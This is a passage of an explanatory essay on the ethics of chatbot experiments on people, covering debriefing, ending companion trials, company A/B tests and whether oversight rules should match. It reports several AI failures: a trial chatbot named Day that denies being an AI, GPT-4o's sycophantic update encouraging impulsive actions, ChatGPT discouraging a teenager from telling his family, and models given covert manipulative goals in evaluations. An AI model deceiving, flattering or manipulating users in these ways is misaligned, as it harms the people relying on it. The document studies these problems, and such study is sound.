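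To reach participants who leave early, investigators could send a short correction through the recruitment site to everyone who exchanged even one message with a misleading chatbot. They should mention this follow-up message on the consent form so that it doesn't come as a surprise. It would be less thorough than a conversation, and some people would ignore it, but it would take little effort to send.

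Finally, a debriefing can't reach the people participants talk to. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The team used mock posts to avoid causing anyone to publish conspiracy theories. If participants had posted for real, the researchers could not have debriefed the people who read the posts.

### When participants have become attached

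A false belief can change in minutes, but attachment to a chatbot may form over weeks and doesn't require a false belief. Most people who are fond of a chatbot already know it is software, so telling them this in a debriefing gives them no new information. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked with a companion chatbot called Day for about a month. They knew it was an AI that imitated human behavior, yet one felt guilty about teasing it and stopped, and another felt a need to make up for hurting its feelings.

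The consent process left out several things. Day used one of two hidden strategies, either pursuing a topic in depth or changing the subject often, and most participants experienced both. The system also wrote a psychological profile of each person and set goals for the next conversation. Day was instructed to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. This contradicted what the researchers had told participants when they enrolled.

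The team revealed all this in stages during a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own conversations and explained what they had found interesting. They then read anonymous excerpts from other people's conversations, which led some to suspect that Day was following a pattern. Next, they saw Day's strategies and goals and the profile it had written of them. Finally, the researchers explained the deception and offered participants the chance to withdraw their data or keep a copy.

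A staged reveal lets researchers learn what people believed before the explanation changes how they remember it, and gives participants time to work some of it out for themselves. But the final stage, when participants read their profiles, could be upsetting. One profile described "deep-seated guilt" and anxiety, and few people expect to read that about themselves after a study about chatting. Investigators who use this design should ask participants whether they want to see their profile, and someone with clinical training should read it before they do.

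Every participant saw the earlier conversations differently after the reveal, but their reactions varied. One concluded that Day had been the "mastermind" of their conversations. Another compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A third would have preferred not to know. Sixteen of the 22 still believed that Day had responded and adapted to them, and many continued to describe it as wanting or deciding things. The study did not measure attachment before and after the reveal, but it suggests that people can learn how a chatbot works and still feel that someone was there.

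Ending such a trial may itself hurt participants. Yun and colleagues mention reports of "genuine grief" and serious mental health crises among users of commercial companions after companies removed affectionate behavior or began charging for it. Those users had chosen their companions and had often used them for a long time, so the end of a month-long trial should usually be less painful. But in a trial, the investigators create the attachment and decide when to end it. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues became sadder about parting from the warmer chatbots, and the investigators prepared them for the parting with a final off-boarding process.

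Researchers have little evidence about how best to end a relationship with a trial chatbot. A few precautions seem sensible:

- Tell people the end date before they start, and remind them of it during the last week.
- Let them say goodbye if they want to, but don't let the chatbot plead with them to stay.
- Let them keep a copy of their conversations.
- Contact them a few weeks later to ask about their mood, their relationships and whether they have replaced the chatbot with another.

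That last contact matters because someone may feel fine on the final day and miss the chatbot a week later. It would also show whether people had picked up a habit in the trial and continued it with a commercial product.

Whether investigators should let people keep using the chatbot is a harder question. Continued access would spare them a sudden loss but prolong their exposure to something the investigators suspect is harmful. Making the chatbot gradually less affectionate might ease the separation, or it might feel like a slow rejection. Experts could reasonably disagree about which is kinder, so investigators could randomly assign participants to a sudden or gradual ending and compare how they are doing a month later.

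## How companies test chatbot behavior on their users

Companies also randomly assign their own users to warmer or cooler chatbots, usually to find out which version people prefer or use more. These A/B tests work statistically much like university trials, but they usually differ in what the company measures and what the users know.

### How an A/B test works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests an update to ChatGPT. The main steps are:

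1. Engineers train one or more candidate versions of the model. Companies can also leave the model alone and change its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation.
2. Staff check each candidate. They run it on test questions, look for dangerous answers and spend time chatting with it.
3. A small share of users gets the candidate, while others keep the current version.
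4. Analysts compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product.
5. If the candidate does better, the company normally releases it to everyone. It then becomes the version that the next candidate has to beat.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give more detail about the measurements. The team, mostly from Meta, tested models for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It typically gave each of two versions to 10% of traffic and compared them over a week, using two measures of engagement:

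*breadth = average share of periods (such as days) in which a user was active*

*depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all*

*lift = 100 × (new version's score ÷ current version's score − 1)*

If people using the current version are active on an average of 2.0 days out of seven, and people using the new version on 2.1, the lift in breadth is 5%. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 had a positive lift. The largest lifts were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

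Both measures track only use, so someone who returns every day because the chatbot cheers them up counts the same as someone who returns because they can't sleep and have nobody else to talk to. Depth also leaves out people who were never active, so a version that drives away casual users can score higher on depth even if nobody uses it more.

Companies also use users' reactions to train later versions of a chatbot. Nie and colleagues built a model that predicted whether someone would write again within ten minutes of a chatbot's reply, and used its predictions to help select training examples. Meta's process repeatedly changed the chatbot's behavior in whatever direction seemed to keep people talking, whereas investigators in a university trial try to keep that behavior fixed.

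A company that compares each candidate version only with the previous one may not notice a slow change. Suppose each of eight updates makes users 3% more dependent by some measure. Each increase may look too small to worry about in a single test, but together the updates make users about 27% more dependent (1.03⁸ ≈ 1.27). To detect this, the company would have to keep some users on an old version for a long time.

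Some A/B tests closely resemble academic trials. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform, to a warm persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. The warm persona increased the number of exchanges with the chatbot by 24.2%. It also increased the number of sessions users had after their first, by 49.4% for socializing and 12.2% for getting tasks done.

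Kirk and colleagues studied a similar question with fewer people, but they also measured emotional health, which the warm chatbots did not improve. The main outcomes in the Agnes experiment were sessions, messages, topics and files, so they can't show whether the extra conversations helped anyone. Li and colleagues warn that the most engaging persona is not always the most valuable, but they are mainly concerned with the cost of computing.

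### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known company experiment on users' emotions predates chatbots like ChatGPT. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread between Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each affected post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

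Software then counted the positive and negative emotional words in people's own posts. The table shows how the share of each changed compared with the control groups, in percentage points.

| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest of these effects was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations. The same people also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which was a larger effect.

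The small averages are only partly reassuring, because they could mean that almost nobody felt any different or that a few people had a much worse week. The researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so the averages do not show which happened.

The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which was required to open an account, as informed consent. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory had been a graduate student there. Cornell's ethics committee decided that the project did not fall under the university's program for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

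That reasoning is harder to accept because the Cornell researchers did more than receive data from a finished experiment. Kramer alone ran it and analyzed the data, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a formal warning to readers but not a retraction. Verma explained that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so. The editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish, but Verma called it a matter of concern that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

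### Koko's use of GPT-3

Koko is a service where people seek emotional support from other users. In October 2022, it let those who gave support draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They could send, edit or reject each draft. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 AI-assisted messages. Koko stopped the test after a few days because, its co-founder Rob Morris said, it "felt kind of sterile."

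Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved. The ratings are weak evidence that GPT-3 gave better support, because senders could discard its worst drafts before recipients saw them.

The controversy was about whether recipients knew that AI had helped write the messages. Morris had tweeted that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine," which seemed to mean that recipients had not known at first. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not informed them. Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the AI's role when users joined, and that each AI-assisted message carried a note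 saying it was written "in collaboration with Koko Bot."

If Morris's account is right, recipients could tell from a note that software had helped to write a message. But they would not have learned from it that they were part of an experiment, or that nobody had established whether GPT-3 was suitable for people in distress.

According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris said the study was "exempt" from informed consent law, citing earlier research by the company that was also exempt. Gizmodo reported that Koko neither needed nor received an ethics committee's approval.

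Morris's claim blurs the difference between exempt studies and studies that the Common Rule doesn't cover. Someone other than the investigators has often confirmed that a study is exempt, whereas a study that isn't covered may have had no outside check. It is also doubtful that the exemption for benign behavioral interventions would have applied to a test on people seeking help with their mental health.

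### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the clearest known case of an A/B test favoring a version the company soon had to withdraw. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said one version, later called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

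Staff who specialized in the chatbot's behavior were less happy with HH, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

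The difference matters because vague unease is easier to overrule than a warning about a known risk. Either way, OpenAI admits that it released the update despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release by Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and the company later acknowledged more serious problems, such as fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

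OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This helps explain why the A/B test did not catch the problem, since the test also relied partly on whether users liked the model.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI described the earlier version, called GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that chief executive Sam Altman had called it, among other versions, too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

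OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and system prompts.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside experts, safer. But some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o by February 13 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*).

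The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over a user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to encourage engagement through sycophantic conversations. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain internal records of how the company tested the model.

### Safeguards in company tests

The table uses OpenAI's account and the Times investigation to separate the safeguards that the GPT-4o test definitely lacked from those that OpenAI may have had in place but didn't describe.

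| Safeguard | Documented as missing | Not described in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | A sycophancy test before launch | Whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the A/B test |
| Consent | | What the users in the test knew about it |
| Monitoring for harm | Searches of conversations for signs of self-harm or distress | Whether any result would have stopped the test early |
| Escalation | Alerts based on such searches | Whether staff had another way to help a user in danger |
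| Debriefing | | Whether users learned afterward which version they had |
| Publication | | The number of users in the test and the size of the effects |

Companies check models before testing them on users. Meta, for example, requires its social chat models to pass automated safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. These checks assess whether a model is safe enough to release, not whether the experiment is ethical.

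Some companies have internal ethics review bodies. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research in Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, such as steering them toward a particular view on public policy, finance or health. For some of them, the team also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics.

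Microsoft Research also has an ethics committee for studies with people, and Facebook, now Meta, announced an internal review process in October 2014, a few months after the outcry over the contagion study. But having such a body does not mean that a company uses it to review routine A/B tests. The participants in Google DeepMind's studies came from crowd-working platforms, so the committee's role in those studies is weak evidence of how the company handles experiments on ordinary users of its products.

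Internal committees can also have conflicts of interest. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that a task may serve a company's goals without being in participants' best interests. Independent chairs should help, especially if they can stop a study the company wants to run.

For consent, Facebook relied on its data policy and Koko on what it told people when they joined. Agreeing to general terms is much weaker consent than agreeing to a particular experiment, because people don't learn what the company will change or how it might affect them. OpenAI's planned opt-in testing would be closer to real consent, but the company said it would add this phase only in some cases.

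The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use people's conversations to improve the chatbot. Even a user who knows about this setting has not necessarily agreed to receive an experimental version of the chatbot.

When OpenAI tested HH, its investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI also acknowledged that its A/B tests didn't have the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

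That was a missed opportunity, because a large A/B test can detect harms that are too rare for a university trial. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to a million people each, and the rate is 0.07% with one and 0.084% with the other. Using the same formula as for the monitoring board's example:

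*difference = 840 − 700 = 140 people*

*z = 0.00014 ÷ 0.000039 ≈ 3.6*

A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. In a university trial with 1,000 people in each arm, the expected numbers of people showing these signs would be 0.7 and 0.84, so the trial could not distinguish the versions. The test size and the second rate are invented, and signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis. Still, a company that counts these signs can learn something about rare harms that outside researchers can't learn from an ordinary trial.

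Users in danger used to depend heavily on the chatbot's own response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, the California teenager whose suicide was mentioned earlier, but also discouraged him from telling his family. A chatbot this inconsistent can't be the only safeguard. OpenAI has since begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts if their children indicate plans to hurt themselves.

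For adults, an equivalent of the phone calls in the Sona study would require staff to read alerts and contact users. Some might consider that a serious invasion of privacy, particularly if they did not know they were in an experiment.

**Debriefing.** Akbulut and colleagues gave their participants a video and written explanation, then a mandatory quiz to check their understanding. Among the company tests described here, OpenAI came closest to this when it publicly explained the GPT-4o update. The company told everyone what had gone wrong, but not who had received HH during the A/B test. Someone who had quit a job after HH encouraged them to could not learn from the explanation that they had been using an experimental version.

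Nie et al. and Li et al. published detailed results, including effect sizes. OpenAI was unusually open about its mistake but gave no figures for the A/B test, saying only that it involved a small number of users. In the Gizmodo article, the psychiatrist John Torous said that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished.

It is hard for outsiders to know how often company tests expose people to harmful behavior. Facebook's experiment became known through a published paper, Koko's because its founder tweeted about it, and OpenAI's because the company released the winning version to everyone. If a version upsets people and loses its A/B test, the company can discard it, and the public may never learn that anyone used it.

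## Should company experiments face the same rules as academic ones?

Holding company and university experiments to the same rules would be one way to close the gap between them. But some bioethicists think people are already too suspicious of company experiments. They argue that a company that doesn't run a test usually changes its product for everyone anyway.

### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer made this argument in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), which uses Facebook's emotional contagion study as a case study. It has two premises and a conclusion:

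1. A company may give version A to all its users without asking them, and it may do the same with version B.
2. If the company chooses between A and B at random for each user, nobody gets anything that the company could not have given them anyway.
3. Therefore, randomizing users between A and B is no worse than giving everyone A or giving everyone B.

People who accept an untested rollout but object to the randomized test are making a mistake, which Meyer calls the "A/B illusion."

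Suppose an employer sends staff a letter about their retirement plan and wonders whether employees would save more if the letter mentioned what colleagues of the same age save. The employer is free to send either version to everyone. Sending each version to a random half exposes nobody to anything the employer couldn't already have sent them, and it is the only reliable way to learn which works better. Warning employees in advance would distort the result.

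In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), Meyer limited the argument to low-risk tests that study how a product affects its users and would not give valid results if users were asked for consent. Meyer does not argue against oversight, and thinks the researchers behind the Facebook study should have sought ethics review voluntarily and debriefed users.

### Do people really object to experiments?

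In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to find out whether the illusion is common. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent catheter infections. One group read that the director had a safety checklist printed on doctors' badges, and a second read that the director put it on posters. A third read that the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average ratings were 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

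The pattern was similar in most of the other scenarios. For the retirement letters, 19% of people objected to each policy and 37% objected to the experiment. Healthcare workers reacted much as other people did. In the studies where the team analyzed written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policies didn't involve consent either.

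Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached the opposite conclusion from six studies of corporate experiments. When people found all the policies in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it deceived participants and ran without their consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly than to the policy itself.

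The same three researchers explained the disagreement in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) with an example about desserts. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. If a cook gives everyone a dairy dessert, or everyone a peanut dessert, 30% will object. If the cook chooses between the two at random for each person, 60% will object because they might get the one they can't eat, even though nobody has anything against experiments.

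The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Meyer and colleagues had asked each person about only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated that comparison by pairing answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They considered the other two scenarios flawed. In one of them, a hospital director knew of two ways to prevent deadly infections and ran an experiment that withheld one from each patient for no stated reason.

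In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment together, so the ratings could be compared without estimation.

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | People who objected only to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
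| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement letters | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

By the critics' own standard, people were averse to the experiment in four of the five scenarios. But across all five, 44% of people ranked the experiment worst of the three options and 37% ranked it best.

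Later studies have not settled how general the aversion is. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) reports surveys of about 5,000 clinicians and laypeople. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated a medical experiment below whichever of its two treatments they liked less. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, another team found the aversion when it repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies that changed details such as the wording and the participants' countries. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the team had changed too much at once to tell which change mattered. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) found strong support for experiments with public policy among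 voters in a representative Dutch survey.

Some people evidently object to an experiment while accepting everything in it, but how many depends heavily on the scenario and its wording. Meyer and Heck's teams used no scenarios involving a chatbot. Surveys also can't show whether the objection is a mistake, because that depends on whether Meyer's premises are true.

### Three chatbot tests

Suppose a company can't decide whether its chatbot should greet people with "Hello" or "What's on your mind?" The company is free to use either greeting, and nobody knows which one users would prefer. The worse one would do little harm, so a consent form would probably annoy people more than the test would.

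Suppose the company suspects that a warmer persona it has designed makes some users dependent. Meyer's argument is strongest if the persona is already in use, because a test that gives half of the users a cooler version exposes nobody to extra warmth and could reveal a harm that would otherwise continue. Meyer thinks a company with inconclusive evidence that its product harms users shirks its responsibility if it does not investigate.

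If the persona is new, the first premise is in doubt. A vague suspicion of harm may not make a release wrong, but good evidence would. With such evidence, the company can't defend the test by comparing it with a release, because the release would be wrong too. There would also be no equipoise between the two versions.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what the company would do without a test. Suppose it has 10 million users and the warm persona would make 1% of them dependent:

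*full release: 10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000 people*

*test with 50,000 people in the warm arm: 50,000 × 1% = 500 people*

The test could spare nearly 100,000 people if the company would otherwise have released the persona to everyone. But if the company would otherwise have dropped the idea, the test harms 500 people for a product nobody needed.

The test also prevents the larger harm only if the company measures dependence and acts on what it finds. If the company looks only at how often people return, the worse version may score better, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Meyer's defense of experiments assumes that companies respond to the results. Meyer thinks a company that keeps its product unchanged after an important finding may at least have to tell users about it.

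In the third case, the company builds a chatbot that pressures people to keep their subscriptions, and increases the pressure until they complain. The company would never release the strongest version, so the first premise fails and the test exposes people to something they would not otherwise have encountered. Meyer similarly argues that Facebook should not test how well it can skew an election, because it should not skew elections at all.

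The company might run the experiment to learn how to prevent manipulation. That would be a better purpose, but the experiment would still be a challenge study. The company could run it with people who had agreed to take part, as Google DeepMind did in its manipulation studies.

Companies have run tests similar to the third case. Meyer's 2018 chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* describes one by the casino company Caesars. An executive, Gary Loveman, suspected that customers would not notice if slot machines kept 7% of the money put into them instead of 5%. He calculated that someone would have to play for about 40 hours to be confident of the difference. The casino set up both kinds of machine, and customers played them equally often. It then switched all its machines to 7%.

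The test is permissible under Meyer's A/B argument if a casino may keep 7% of everyone's money. But its purpose was to find out how much more the company could take without customers noticing, and Meyer uses the example to show that some tests do not serve customers' interests. The A/B argument compares a test with a rollout and does not establish whether the rollout itself is fair.

A test by the dating site OkCupid is harder to classify. The site told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm had rated them as bad ones, and told other pairs the reverse. Meyer defends the test because OkCupid did not know whether its algorithm worked, so it withheld nothing it knew to be accurate. That defense seems incomplete, because OkCupid misreported what it had calculated whether or not the algorithm worked, and it could hardly have justified giving every user a false score.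 The likely harm was small, perhaps some disappointing messages, but the first premise still fails for the false scores.

### The case for equal rules

The simplest argument for equal rules is that people who face the same risk deserve the same protection. Someone who spends a month with an affectionate chatbot faces about the same risks, including dependence, whether a university assigned it for a publishable study or a company assigned it to improve a product. Yet usually only the university has to get consent and outside review.

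Companies also have a conflict of interest. Meyer explains that ethics committees exist because researchers can't be trusted to judge their own studies impartially, "not because they're bad people but because they're people." The same concern applies at least as much to a company that earns more when people use its chatbot more.

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that social media and generative AI companies now constantly experiment on people without checks comparable to those in medicine. Bioethicists developed the medical rules after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Taylor counts ordinary product releases as experiments, along with A/B tests, because companies release unfinished software and observe what people do with it. Much current regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI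 safely, even though they are the subjects of these experiments. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to cover these practices.

Taylor and Meyer both regard the release of an untested product as a kind of experiment, and Meyer adds that it is an uncontrolled one from which nobody learns much. Meyer concludes that people should be less suspicious of tests, while Taylor concludes that regulators should pay more attention to releases. The A/B argument is compatible with both conclusions, because it shows that a test and a rollout of the same versions deserve similar treatment, but not whether that treatment should be lenient or strict.

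Taylor's proposal has a practical weakness. If every release is an experiment, regulators need some way to decide which to examine, and the essay doesn't propose one.

### The case against equal rules

Meyer accepts the common argument that users who dislike a company's experiments can leave, but only where there is real competition, since people can't easily leave a monopoly or a market in which every company runs similar tests. People also can't decide to leave a test they don't know about.

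Meyer suggests that companies could ask users to accept separate research terms and pass a short quiz on them. This would be better than relying on terms of service that almost nobody reads. People who opt in may differ from those who don't, so the results could be biased. But a company could start with volunteers and include other users only if the first results were reassuring.

The law protects customers mostly after they have been harmed, which weakens the argument that it makes ethics review of company experiments unnecessary. Regulators can act against deceptive products, and people who are hurt can sue, but someone who never knew about a test will struggle to show which version they had. Drug trials need ethics review even though drug companies can also be sued.

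The cost of review is a stronger objection. According to Kohavi et al. (2026), in *Power Analysis Is Essential*, Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. If five committee members spent an hour on each, and each member worked 2,000 hours a year, the company would need the equivalent of 250 full-time reviewers:

*100,000 tests × 5 hours ÷ 2,000 hours = 250 reviewers*

Most of their work would probably concern changes as trivial as a greeting.

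Review could also delay improvements, and rules that apply only to tests make untested rollouts more attractive. Suppose a company has written what it believes is a better response for users who mention suicide. If it needs approval to test the response but not to release it, it can give everyone the response at once. It would then have no control group and might never learn whether the response helped.

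Meyer describes experiments on retirement letters in which some university ethics committees required economists to debrief employees afterward. Managers refused because they feared employees would be angry, so the experiments did not go ahead and the managers chose a policy by intuition.

Extending the Common Rule to companies might not protect users much. A company could describe a test as quality improvement instead of research and keep the results private. Meyer expects many would do so, and the public would learn less about how products affect people. Many other company tests would be exempt or qualify for a waiver of consent.

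These are good reasons not to copy the Common Rule, but they don't refute the principle that people who face equal risks should get equal protection. If a rule covered risky changes whether or not the company tested them, companies couldn't avoid review by skipping the test.

### Is academic review too strict?

Relaxing the rules for universities could also make them more equal. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, argued in a 2010 speech that the distinction between research and ordinary practice has led to too much protection for research subjects and too little for patients. Meyer would add users of untested products to those with too little. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* describes a similar movement in medicine, whose supporters want to run simple trials without ethics approval when they compare small changes in care that hospitals already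 make or would make anyway.

Meyer also criticizes how ethics committees work. Many members are not experts in ethics or in the methods of the studies they review, and they often don't base their decisions on evidence about risk. Researchers usually can't appeal those decisions. A committee may face a scandal if it approves a harmful study, but if it blocks a useful one, the people the study would have helped will probably never know.

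The exemption for the Sona trial seems to be an example of the opposite error. The same system can be too strict about a ten-minute conversation and too lax about a month-long one. Meyer accepts that committees err in both directions and notes that they rarely check what researchers do after approval.

Meyer would prefer companies to experiment on the review process itself, but does not expect them to do so. They would try several kinds of review board, compare them with one another and with having no board, and adopt whatever worked best.

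### Sorting tests by risk

A more modest approach would be to review only the tests that need it. Since about 2007, Google has had a council of engineers who look over proposed experiments using a short checklist. Their main concern is whether the design is sound, but the same method could screen for risk. A checklist for chatbots might ask:

- Would the company be willing to give every version to all its users?
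- Is there evidence that any version harms people?
- Will the test measure that harm, and what result would stop it?

The two greetings would pass the checklist in a minute. The warm persona would go to a board, even if the company planned to release it without a test. The board could require monitoring and debriefing, or refuse permission. It would reject the manipulative version or allow it only with people who had agreed to take part. A university could use the same checklist so that its committee would not have to review trials like the one with the greetings.

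This approach depends on who sorts the experiments. In response to Meyer's op-ed, the law professor Ryan Calo objected that some A/B tests are acceptable and others are not, and that outsiders can't tell which is which if companies give no notice. Calo has proposed that companies set up review boards for research on consumers. At Facebook, a group of five employees reviewed the most complex projects, and the company sometimes consulted outside experts. The genetic testing company 23andMe sends most of its research to an external ethics committee.

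Meyer wants company boards to hear from outside ethicists and ordinary users, partly because staff forget what users don't know. Much of the anger about Facebook's study came from people who had not realized that an algorithm had always chosen which posts they saw. Facebook's employees took this for granted, but they could have learned from a few users before the experiment that not everyone knew it.

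## Does the difference in oversight push safety research out of universities?

If a university team needs approval for a trial that a company can start without asking anyone outside, research on harmful chatbot behavior may move to companies, or nobody may do it. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Universities review such trials more strictly in practice than companies or government institutes do.
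2. The review costs researchers enough to change what they study.
3. The studies they give up move to companies or government institutes, or never happen.
4. Those studies matter for safety.

There is good evidence that universities have stricter oversight than companies and that more of these studies are needed. There is much less evidence about which studies researchers give up because of ethics review, or where, if anywhere, those studies are done instead.

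### How long review takes

The American Association of University Professors' *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* confirms that many universities review even research that the Common Rule doesn't cover. Researchers often complain about review delays, but few universities seem to publish their review times. Boston University Medical Campus's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives the times from submission to final decision for the third quarter of 2026.

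| Type of review | Submissions | Median | Three-quarters finished within | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 81 | 7 days | 17 days | 50 days |
| Expedited (without a full committee meeting) | 32 | 5 days | 11 days | 108 days |
| Full committee | 9 | 22 days | 41 days | 109 days |

Two-thirds of the submissions were exempt, and even a full review typically took about three weeks, which is not long compared with the months it takes to design and run a four-week trial. In a survey covering 92 studies, 91% of the lead investigators agreed that the review time was acceptable. But the survey reached only people who had received a decision, so it missed anyone who gave up before getting one. The review times also exclude the time spent preparing an application.

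Investigators seem to mind slow reviews most. PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, describes a University of Michigan survey of 1,800 investigators. They supported the idea of ethics review but objected to how committees carried it out, and the odds of dissatisfaction rose sharply when approval took more than four weeks. The survey measured dissatisfaction, though, and dissatisfied investigators may still run their studies.

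Unpredictable reviews may deter researchers more than the typical delay does. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes how 68 hospitals reviewed the same study plan. Approval took from 1 to 303 days. Some hospitals exempted the study, most gave it expedited review and 17% sent it to a full committee. The Common Rule now generally requires federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single review committee, which should prevent much of this duplication.

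Ethics committees at different institutions can reach different decisions about the same study. Relias Media's *Social scientists take issue with IRB aversion to risk* describes a researcher, Vander Putten, who wanted to survey staff at several institutions about their attitudes to research. Vander Putten's own committee approved the survey, but several of the other institutions' committees rejected it. If committees can't agree about a staff survey, an investigator planning a month-long trial of a manipulative chatbot can hardly predict what they will decide.

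### A trial that kept to one conversation

Researchers have occasionally dropped experiments because of ethics review, such as the one on retirement letters that Meyer describes. Nobody seems to have counted how many chatbot trials researchers have dropped or scaled down for this reason.

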